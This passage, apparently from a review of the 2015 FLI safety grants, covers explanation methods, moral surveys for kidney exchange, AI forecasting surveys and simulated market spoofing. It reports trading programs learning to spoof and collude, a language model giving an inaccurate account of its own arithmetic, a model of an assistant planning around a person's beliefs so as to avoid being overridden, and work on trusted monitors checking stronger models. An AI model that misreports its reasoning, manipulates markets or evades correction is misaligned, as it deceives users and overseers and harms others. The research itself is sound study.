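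Work published in 2025 used different methods for questions that people had tried to answer with one. Tyler Chang and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model to its training text. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom predicted the effect of deleting data almost perfectly by calculating derivatives through the whole training run, but this requires replaying the run, which takes a lot of computation. OLMoTrace, which Koh helped to develop, searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for word-for-word matches with a model's answer, though the model may not have learned the words from the matching passages.

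### Robots that describe their routes

Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon worked on explaining robots' actions to the people who work near them. Her four CoBots had driven more than 1,000 km through the university's buildings, carrying things and escorting visitors. Only an engineer could read their logs, but an office worker might want to know why a robot was late.

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization* (2016), wrote a program that turns a route into English. It has three settings:

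| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Coordinates; distances and angles; left and right turns; rooms and landmarks |
| Locality | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one place |
| Specificity | An overview; a summary of each floor; every stretch of the route |

The program describes a robot's trip by selecting the relevant part of the route, dividing it into stretches and filling in a sentence template for each. For one trip from the third floor to the seventh, the detailed version with landmarks includes two corridors, the elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. A short version covers only the seventh floor and gives the robot's distance and time as 56.18 metres and 75 seconds.

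The team generated narrations of 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the other settings, and overviews averaged 10 to 18. This showed that the settings worked, but nobody judged whether the narrations were helpful.

A second paper, which Veloso (2017) included in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, describes a way for people to change the narration by asking. The researchers collected 2,400 requests from 100 online workers and trained a classifier to recognise which setting a person wanted to change, and in which direction. For example, "OK, now only tell me about the open area" narrows the locality, and a request to rephrase the story in terms of what the robot computed switches it to coordinates. The best classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six possibilities.

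The classifier did worse when seven people tried it in 84 exchanges, identifying the intended change in 46 (55%). The researchers put overall success at 64% by also counting cases where the classifier chose the wrong change but the user was satisfied. Users said the new narration fully matched what they expected in 40 exchanges (48%). Workers in the online survey had been asked for a "brief" or "thorough" account, which may have led them to use words that the classifier could easily recognise.

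The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists both papers, but only the second names FLI in its funding note. In a related project, Zhu, Perera and colleagues worked with Veloso on a robot that describes kitchen tasks (*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*). Newer systems use language models instead of fixed templates. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) has three modes, ranging from alerts that need the user's attention to full technical detail for debugging. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) organises a robot's history into layers, from raw sensor readings up to goals. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) varies how much detail the robot gives and, separately, whether it justifies its action. These settings resemble Veloso's, but that doesn't show that the developers took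 them from her.

### Anomalies, harmful plans and AI police

Thomas Dietterich's group wanted to help analysts who receive alarms without explanations. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that reveals one feature of a flagged item at a time until the analyst can judge the item. For a suspicious card payment, the program might show the amount first and then the country. The team tested several ways of ordering the features on real datasets with simulated experts. The paper dates from March 2015, before FLI chose the grants, so it is background to Dietterich's project rather than a result of it. FLI lists a 2016 talk by Alan Fern and Dietterich, "Toward Explainable Uncertainty", under the grant.

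Daniel Weld's project at the University of Washington, "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*), was about planning programs that can't tell harmful side effects from harmless ones. Weld proposed social norms that a planner would never knowingly violate, but FLI's list, which stops in 2016, has only a newspaper commentary by him. In 2018 Weld and Gagan Bansal published "The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence", which acknowledges FLI's support. They recommend using a model simple enough to understand or, failing that, explaining a complex one through a simpler approximation that users can question. In one of their examples, a simple medical model had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care and they survived more often.

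Adrian Weller's one-year project at Cambridge was about AI agents that would police other agents by reporting unusual behaviour and perhaps setting traps for those that misbehave. Weller also planned simple models of agents that evolve. FLI lists workshops that he helped to organise but no paper on policing. Developers now often use one AI model to monitor another, and in 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways for a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger one's code. There is no sign that this work grew out of Weller's project.

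### A helpful explanation can be wrong

Veloso's narrations are reliable about where a robot went because the program builds them from the route data, but they don't explain why it went that way. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a thesis from Veloso's group, distinguishes "I came by Fifth Avenue" from "I came by Fifth Avenue because it was the shortest route".

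Selvaraj tried to explain the decisions of a neural network that recognised which floor a CoBot had reached. One program marked the parts of the camera image that most affected the network's answer, and a second network named the objects there. Such an explanation can be plausible but wrong. For example, if the floor network responded to the colour of the carpet under a chair, the second network might name the chair. Selvaraj therefore compared marking methods by pasting the pixels each one marked onto a blurred copy of the image and measuring how much of the floor network's confidence returned. This tests whether the marked pixels affect the answer, but not whether the second network describes them correctly.

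Asking users whether they like an explanation can't replace such tests. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular explanation methods marked nearly the same parts of an image even after the researchers replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones. Weller warned in 2017 that a company might offer explanations mainly to make people comfortable enough to keep using its product.

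Language models can now produce fluent explanations of their answers, which makes this problem harder to notice. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its reply instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

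The 2015 grants contributed little to the method behind that finding. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Much of this field grew out of work that Chris Olah and others did at Google, then at OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with pictures of what individual artificial neurons respond to. The US defence department was also a far larger sponsor of explainable AI in general. The grants' clearest contribution to current research is the use of influence functions to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Koh and Liang distinguished this from studies of how a fixed model reaches its predictions.

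## Surveys of moral judgements and of researchers' forecasts

Two of the 2015 teams got their main evidence from surveys. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University (grant of $200,000) asked members of the public for moral judgements that it could build into software. Katja Grace's AI Impacts (grant of $49,310) asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

In 2017 the computer scientist Conitzer, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others proposed two general ways to give machines moral judgement, so that programmers wouldn't have to invent new rules for every application. One extends game theory. Suppose Ann gives Bob $100, the money triples on the way, and Bob keeps all $300. Most people would call this a betrayal because Ann trusted him. The payoffs show only who ended up with the money, so the theory needs some way to represent trust. The other trains a program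 on people's judgements of many cases, each described by its morally relevant features. The team tried this on kidney transplants.

### Breaking ties between patients

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses public opinion to break the ties. Its funding note names Conitzer's FLI project, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and a Duke program also funded the study.

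The team first asked 100 online workers which features of a patient should count and which should not. Age had the most support, with 80 in favour and 10 against, followed by health habits such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably increased that support.

Another 289 people then chose between invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and everyone judged all 28. Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

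probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

RLHF uses the same rule for a language model's answers, with e^r as the score.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | In remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 56% | 0.070 |
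| 30 | 5 a day | In remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | In remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | In remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or 60%, of people would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker rather than a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if neither has cancer.

The matching program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike. It then picks, from the solutions with that many transplants, the one with the highest total score. It therefore never gives up a transplant to favour a high-scoring patient. The researchers had asked people to choose only between single patients, so they had no evidence about whether anyone would choose one patient over two.

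Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, while the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old above both have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of them but not both. The program chooses the 30-year-old every time, although the model predicts that four in ten people would disagree.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary program matched about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. The adapted program matched the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, so few matches are available. Other pairs were matched about as often under both programs.

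The program made nearly the same matches when the researchers replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, keeping the order. An exchange that wanted to copy the method could therefore probably skip the statistics and just ask people for a ranking.

### Is the popular answer the right one?

One objection is that counting opinions doesn't make them ethical. The respondents spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, and nobody told them the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They may have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they blamed them, without any view about who would benefit more from a kidney.

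Freedman and colleagues accept much of this. They don't recommend using their weights, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons and get expert advice. They defend the method as a compromise between having a machine apply an ethical theory and having it only imitate examples. Someone has to choose the theory, and even a harmless-sounding rule such as "minimize harm" could have disastrous results. A machine that only imitates examples may learn prejudices that people would reject on reflection. At Duke, people first decided which features were relevant, and the program could learn only from those. Most didn't think race was acceptable, so the profiles left it out.

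This filter is still a vote, and the researchers acknowledge that subtler biases can get through it. But exchanges already weight patients differently, and committees often set those weights ad hoc and with little explanation. A survey has the advantage that anyone can see where the weights came from and dispute them.

Averaging also hides disagreement, as the 60% case shows. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused the Duke team's data to address this. It estimates how preferences vary between people. Its algorithm then draws new weights from that range as it makes matches, rather than using one fixed set, so a minority view sometimes determines a match.

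The judgements may not be stable either. In 2024 Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, including Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong, asked the same people the same kidney questions ten times over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. Random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of respondents, so they are unlikely to change the order of the table above. They are a bigger problem for a program meant to represent one person, such as a particular surgeon, because it may learn from answers that reflect a passing mood.

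### How far a person may depart from an ethical ranking

Francesca Rossi's project at the University of Padova was about choices in which people's preferences conflict with ethical principles. In 2018 Rossi, Andrea Loreggia and colleagues proposed measuring the conflict as a distance between two rankings of the options, one based on the person's preferences and one based on the principles. The distance is roughly the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

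Suppose someone ranks four ways to travel as plane, train, car, bus, and the ethical ranking is bus, train, car, plane. The two rankings disagree on five of the six pairs, so the distance between them is 0.83. If the designers allow a distance of up to 0.5, the system moves down the person's list until it reaches an option close enough to the top of the ethical ranking. If "close enough" means within one place, it stops at the train. If the distance had been below 0.5, the person would have got their first choice.

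Real choices have too many options to list, so the method stores rankings as rules, such as "if it's raining, prefer the car to the bus", and uses the rules to estimate the distance between rankings. A person still has to write the ethical ranking and set the limits. Counting all pairs equally is also risky. If someone's ranking of ten options matches the ethical ranking except that it puts the worst option first, the two rankings disagree on only 9 of 45 pairs, so the distance is 0.2 and the system allows the worst option.

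### AI Impacts before the survey

AI Impacts tries to answer questions that matter to decision-makers about the future of AI. Its grant helped pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. According to the project summary on the Future of Life Institute's program page, the group was already working on two questions when it applied.

The first was when computers would have enough power to run something as complex as a brain. AI Impacts compared computers with the brain by how fast they move information, using a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many connections in a large network a machine can follow each second. It assumed that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion connections a second. The fastest supercomputers of 2015 were already within this range. The estimate assumes that communication is the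 right thing to compare, and it leaves out the time people would need to write the software.

The group also looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, to judge whether AI might also advance suddenly. By 2020 it had found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the earlier rate, on some measure. The first nuclear weapons did this for explosive power. Such jumps are therefore possible but rare, though the odds for AI can't be worked out from a list of famous inventions.

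### One question, two answers

The group's best-known work is its 2016 survey. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on it would be less likely to select themselves. Those who replied had fewer citations on average than those who didn't, but citation counts didn't predict forecasts.

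Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which the survey defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. A separate group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years, in 2138.

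The two events are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so the second date shouldn't be much later than the first, but it was 77 years later. Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of particular jobs that are hard to imagine a machine doing, but nobody has established the cause.

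A smaller change of wording also shifted the forecasts. Half the time, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year by which the chance would reach it. Otherwise they gave a number of years and asked for the probability. Respondents who named years gave dates about 30% sooner. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which wording was more accurate, so they averaged the results.

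Forecasts also varied with where researchers had been undergraduates. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in 74.

The paper's acknowledgements list FLI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, but no specific grant. The survey ran in May and June 2016, when Grace had FLI funding, but co-author Owain Evans also held a 2015 FLI grant. FLI therefore helped to pay for the survey, but it is not known how much it paid or through which grant.

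### Later rounds

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey that reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Because wording has such large effects, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable and repeats almost all of the 2016 questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next round, which extended the survey from two publication venues to six.

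| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date changed little over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the following year. The release of ChatGPT between the last two rounds is probably part of the reason. The dates for the two questions have been at least 69 years apart in every round.

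The newest round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Each combined date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's three estimates and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

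### The forecasts against events

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts. Each date below is when the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the milestone would have been reached.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No program had done so by then |
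| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots were folding mixed laundry by 2024, but slowly |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No general-purpose robot could by then |
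| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 benchmark games in 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US history exam in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a recent paper in 2025, when the best student had 90 |
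| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 |

If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half the milestones would arrive before their 50% dates and half after, and the first seven rows roughly fit that. But the errors have a pattern, with dates too early for robots handling laundry and LEGO and too late for machines writing and coding. The forecast for the mathematics milestone was off by 33 years. That milestone also requires AI to choose which theorems to prove, and people supplied most of the open problems, but this can't account for such a large gap. Only 31 people answered that question in 2016, so the forecast date was imprecise.

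Larger samples didn't fix the problem. In 2023, as VentureBeat reports, the median forecast was 22 years for publishable theorems and 27 for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by December 2024 the median date for such a solution was about 2054. Todd adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the researchers forecast a wait of about 30.

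AI researchers weren't unusually bad at forecasting AI progress. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

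Short-term forecasts of specific test scores can be more accurate. The research group Epoch AI checked predictions of 2025 scores on five tests related to AI research and found that the median prediction was mostly accurate. The forecasters were mainly junior AI professionals who already expected rapid progress, so they may have done well because of those views or because they were predicting only a short time ahead.

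The largest forecasts can't be checked yet. In 2016 the median forecast of the time until machines could do an AI researcher's job was 80 years among respondents from Europe and 124 among those from North America. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. That is also a forecast, so it can't show that the survey was wrong, but the two differ so much that at least one must be far off.

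### What the surveys are good for

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace describes the dates as rough estimates and gives reasons other than reliability for collecting them. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and the median has not fallen below 5% since.

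Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply, and the 2023 response rate of about 15% leaves room for such a bias. But respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the concern extends beyond a few activists, though it isn't evidence that the 5% figure is right, especially as the same researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by decades.

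GovAI, a research group on AI governance then based at Oxford, reports that the first survey paper was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 by one measure of online attention. Analysts still rely on the later rounds of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the 2047 median with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates are in the 2030s. It also gives the 2116 date for full automation, and attributes the gap between 2047 and 2116 partly to the time needed for economic deployment. The survey's definition doesn't support that explanation, because it covers only when people could build the machines. Deployment time is therefore not a good reason to plan around 2047 and disregard 2116.

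## Simulations and economic models

Six of the 2015 projects relied on simulations or other models. Michael Wellman, David Parkes and Michael Webb studied markets and economies, while Seth Baum, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Bart Selman studied the arrival of machines much smarter than people. The assumptions most worth checking in each project are those that would reverse its conclusion if they were wrong.

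### Spoofing a simulated market

Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studied how AI could threaten the financial system. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) reports that algorithms already managed over half of US share trading, and that Wellman worried they would learn to manipulate prices. One way to do this is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. In 2015 US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao, whose program allegedly placed about $200 million of bets that the market would fall and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

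Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market for a single security in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the study under the same title. Both papers list only the US National Science Foundation as a funder. Kumar describes the spoofing experiments as part of Wellman's FLI project, but the only paper Kumar lists for the project is about the ethics of trading agents. The spoofing papers therefore don't strictly count as grant outputs.

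In the simulation, 28 or 65 traders arrive at random times. Each has private reasons to buy or sell and a rough estimate of the security's final value. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book, the public list of unfilled orders. Learning traders use it to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then choose the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a share is worth $105 to a buyer that learns from past orders. The buyer remembers six orders that suggest a bid of $99 would succeed, and four bids of $99 or more that failed. It estimates a 6/10 chance of success, so the expected gain from bidding $99 is 0.6 × $6 = $3.60. A bid of $101 seems 80% likely to succeed, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $4 = $3.20, so the buyer bids $99. A spoofer then places 20 bids at $99, just below the best real bid of $100, and they go unfilled. The buyer now estimates that a $99 bid has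 a 6/30, or 20%, chance of success, which lowers its expected gain to $1.20. It bids $101 instead, which raises the price even though nobody wants the share more than before.

The simulated spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the best real bid. It never had to buy them, because the other traders dealt in single units and the spoofer could react instantly to any change. Real spoofers run some risk that somebody will accept their orders.

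Spoofing works only if traders choose to learn from the order book, so the researchers gave the simulated traders seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning strategies, and looked for a mix that formed a Nash equilibrium. The search starts with everyone using the same strategy and simulates what one trader would gain by switching. If switching helps, the search adds the new strategy to the mix and repeats the test. To save time, the researchers approximated the 28-trader market with a four-player game, in which one player represents the trader who may switch and the other three each represent nine traders. The results are provisional because any equilibrium they found might not hold if traders could use strategies outside these eleven.

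Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the order book in most of the market conditions tested, which generally made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains. When a spoofer joined a 28-trader market and nobody changed strategy, the learning traders lost a combined 184 on average and the others gained 19, out of total gains of roughly 18,000. In a separate test, a spoofer that bought one unit, misled the market and then sold made 206.1, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing. Spoofing therefore cost the other traders much more than it earned the spoofer, though a spoofer that traded more units might have made more.

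When traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer used the order book, but in most markets some still did, so spoofing continued to work. Spoofing did the most damage where it led all traders to stop using the order book. In one 28-trader market without spoofing, the researchers found an equilibrium in which 58% of traders used the order book and total gains were 17,947. With a spoofer, the only equilibrium they found had no traders using the order book and total gains of 16,774, about 6.5% less.

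### Hiding part of the order book

Spoofing is hard to police because a regulator has to show that the trader meant to cancel an order when placing it, and honest traders often cancel orders too. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq. Some economists have proposed a cancellation fee, but critics say it would discourage traders who make it easier for others to buy and sell.

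Wang and colleagues proposed that exchanges hide the best few prices on each side of the order book. Spoof orders would then be further from the prices at which people trade, and the spoofer couldn't see how many real orders were ahead of them. But honest traders would lose information too. The table shows the total gains of 64 ordinary traders when one additional trader could choose whether to spoof. Some cells have two figures because there was more than one equilibrium.

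| Market | Nothing hidden | Best price hidden | Best four prices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks to value, poor private estimates | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,664 to 41,672 |
| Medium shocks, medium estimates | 41,753 to 41,777 | 41,890 to 42,033 | 38,917 or 41,769 |
| Large shocks, good private estimates | 41,710 | 41,192 or 41,593 | About 39,680 |

Hiding one price stopped all spoofing in the first market and in three of the four equilibria in the second. The benefit was less than 1% of total gains. In the third market, hiding prices cost ordinary traders more than it saved them, because orders were out of date by the time they became visible. An exchange would have to know which kind of market it was running, and conditions can change within a day.

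A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders. In the simulations, this took several attempts each time and risked unwanted purchases, so it was rarely worthwhile. Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring orders at the price level where spoofers usually place theirs. The learning traders lost little by doing this, since the best bid and offer are the most informative prices, but a spoofer can respond by moving to another level.

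Wellman's proposal also included a study of how sudden price movements spread through networks of debt. Kumar's 2016 list has no paper on this.

### Programs that learn to manipulate or collude

Wellman continued the work with others. In *The Effect of Liquidity* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues found that spoofing earned much less and did less harm in markets with plenty of orders. This suggests that regulators should watch thinly traded securities most closely.

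The Michigan researchers wrote their program's spoofing strategy themselves, but Wellman was more concerned that a program could discover manipulation on its own. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) addressed this concern. It first confirmed, over 1,160 simulated days, that spoofing harmed fast traders who predict prices from the order book. According to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), David Byrd then trained one program that discovers spoofing by trial and error and another that recognises and discourages it.

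Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that such learning can happen without any intention to deceive. In their model, no single order is manipulative, but the program learns that placing certain orders in a certain sequence is profitable. They report that conditions on Nasdaq make this possible. A law that defines spoofing by the trader's intention is hard to apply to such cases.

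Programs can also learn to collude. In 2025 Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported that simulated trading programs learned, without communicating, to hold back from competing and so earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Some learned to punish rivals that traded too aggressively, while others permanently stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results. Only the first behavior resembled an agreement, but both had a similar effect on the market.

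Official bodies now describe similar dangers. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of how financial firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. Wellman described related risks in 2016, but this doesn't show that either body relied on the project.

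The Michigan simulations are still a point of comparison for new research. *TradeGauntlet* tests combinations of controls on trading agents, including some built on language models. One control limits how far visible orders can move prices, and the paper compares this control to hiding part of the order book.

### Rules for systems of many AIs

Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, studied how to reward individual AIs so that they behave well as a group. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher David Parkes*, gives the example of a self-driving car in which separate systems steer, brake and watch for obstacles. Parkes drew on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested participants to a good collective result.

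Suppose two delivery robots with different owners want the same elevator. Going first is worth $6 to robot A and $10 to robot B. If the building lets whichever robot reports the higher value go first, both will exaggerate. But if the winner must pay the amount the other robot reported, neither can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. When both are honest, B goes first, pays $6 and is $4 better off. If A claims $12 while B is honest, A wins but pays $10 for something worth $6, so it loses $4.

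The rule assumes that the robots act separately. If they had the same owner, A could report zero and B would go first without paying. The rule also requires somebody to collect the reports and payments, whereas Parkes wanted to study systems with no manager. In 2016 Kumar listed a planned paper on transferring rewards between AIs.

The two finished papers on Kumar's list are about privacy. One, which Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote, is about Bayesian inference. The other, by Aristide Tossou and Christos Dimitrakakis, is about bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns only the result of the one it chose. For example, a clinic might test two drugs while giving more patients the one that seems better. If it publishes a running total that goes from 60 recoveries to 61, anyone who knows which patient was treated that day can tell that the patient recovered.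 Adding random noise to the total protects the patient but makes the clinic slower to identify the better drug.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis reduced this extra loss by updating the noisy averages only at intervals. They showed that, under a relaxed definition of privacy, the loss need not keep growing with the number of patients. In 2018 Roshan Shariff and Or Sheffet proved that it must grow under the stricter standard definition, though only slowly.

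Kumar also lists a planned paper on a "helper agent". Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues published work on this problem in 2017. In their model, a person and an AI have the same goal but different beliefs about how the world works, and the AI's are correct. The AI commits to a plan, and the person responds based on their mistaken beliefs.

For example, a car's assistant can drive safely in the fast lane, which would be worth 10 to both it and the driver. The driver wrongly thinks this is dangerous and would take over, reducing the value to 4. In the slow lane, worth 7, the driver would leave the assistant alone. An assistant that ignores the driver's mistake chooses the fast lane and gets 4, while one that allows for it chooses the slow lane and gets 7. The researchers found that allowing for such mistakes can help a great deal when the person's view differs widely from the assistant's.

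This complements the off-switch game, in which the robot was uncertain about what the person wanted. Here the AI knows the goal, but the model assumes that the AI's view of the world is correct. If the driver is right about the danger, the same method helps a mistaken AI avoid correction.

Other researchers have studied similar assistants without any apparent connection to the grant. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advises people without knowing their goals or biases. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, it did better when it inferred those biases than when it ignored them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) penalizes the assistant for each intervention, which discourages advice that isn't useful enough.

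Parkes still works on these questions, and his list of *Publications* includes 2025 papers on using deep learning to design economic policies and on the risks of systems with many AIs. In 2020 Stephan Zheng, Parkes and colleagues simulated an economy in which both the workers and the tax authority learn. The AI-designed taxes scored 16% higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than taxes set by a leading formula from economics. That result is for simulated workers who gather materials and build houses, but real taxpayers have many more ways to avoid a tax.

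### Paying for an automated economy

Webb, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, set out to find the best taxes and subsidies for the move to a fully automated economy. Kumar (2016) reprints a description of the problem in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*: technological progress depends on human effort, which high taxes discourage, but as machines replace workers, the remaining workers may have to support more people.

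Suppose each unemployed person receives 30% of a worker's income, and only workers pay tax. If 20% of people are unemployed, the tax rate has to be 0.3 × 20/80 = 7.5%. The rate is 30% at 50% unemployment and 70% at 70% unemployment. If a rate that high makes people work less, it has to rise further to raise the same amount of money.

The most important assumption is that only workers pay taxes. In an automated economy, most income would go to the owners of machines. Taxing them could relieve the pressure on workers, but it might also discourage investment. Progress would also depend less on human effort if machines did more of the research.

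FLI lists no paper by Webb, and Webb's best-known later work is on different questions. In a 2020 paper with Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and John Van Reenen, Webb found that progress was taking more and more effort. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports the proposal's premise that progress depended on people, at least until the paper appeared.

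Webb also compared the wording of patents with descriptions of jobs to estimate which jobs each technology could affect. Employment and pay had since fallen in occupations that closely matched earlier patents for robots and software. AI patents mostly matched highly skilled work, so Webb predicted that AI would narrow the gap between high and low earners but would not affect the top 1%. Language models have since proved useful for much skilled work, as Webb's comparison suggested. The prediction about pay is less certain because it assumes that AI will replace workers as earlier machines did, but AI could instead make some of them more productive.

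Other economists also studied the tax question. In 2022 Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles published a model in which governments should tax robots while workers who can't change occupation are still working, then stop once those workers retire. The temporary tax makes sense only if younger people can train for work that robots don't do, and the fully automated economy that Webb studied would have no such work.

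### How likely is a catastrophe?

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set out to map how people might build artificial superintelligence, AI much more intelligent than people in all respects. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) uses fault trees to show which combinations of events could lead to disaster, and influence diagrams, which add the decisions people could make to prevent it.

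A simplified tree with invented probabilities shows how the method works:

```
Catastrophe (needs all three branches)
├── 1. People build a superintelligence: 0.5
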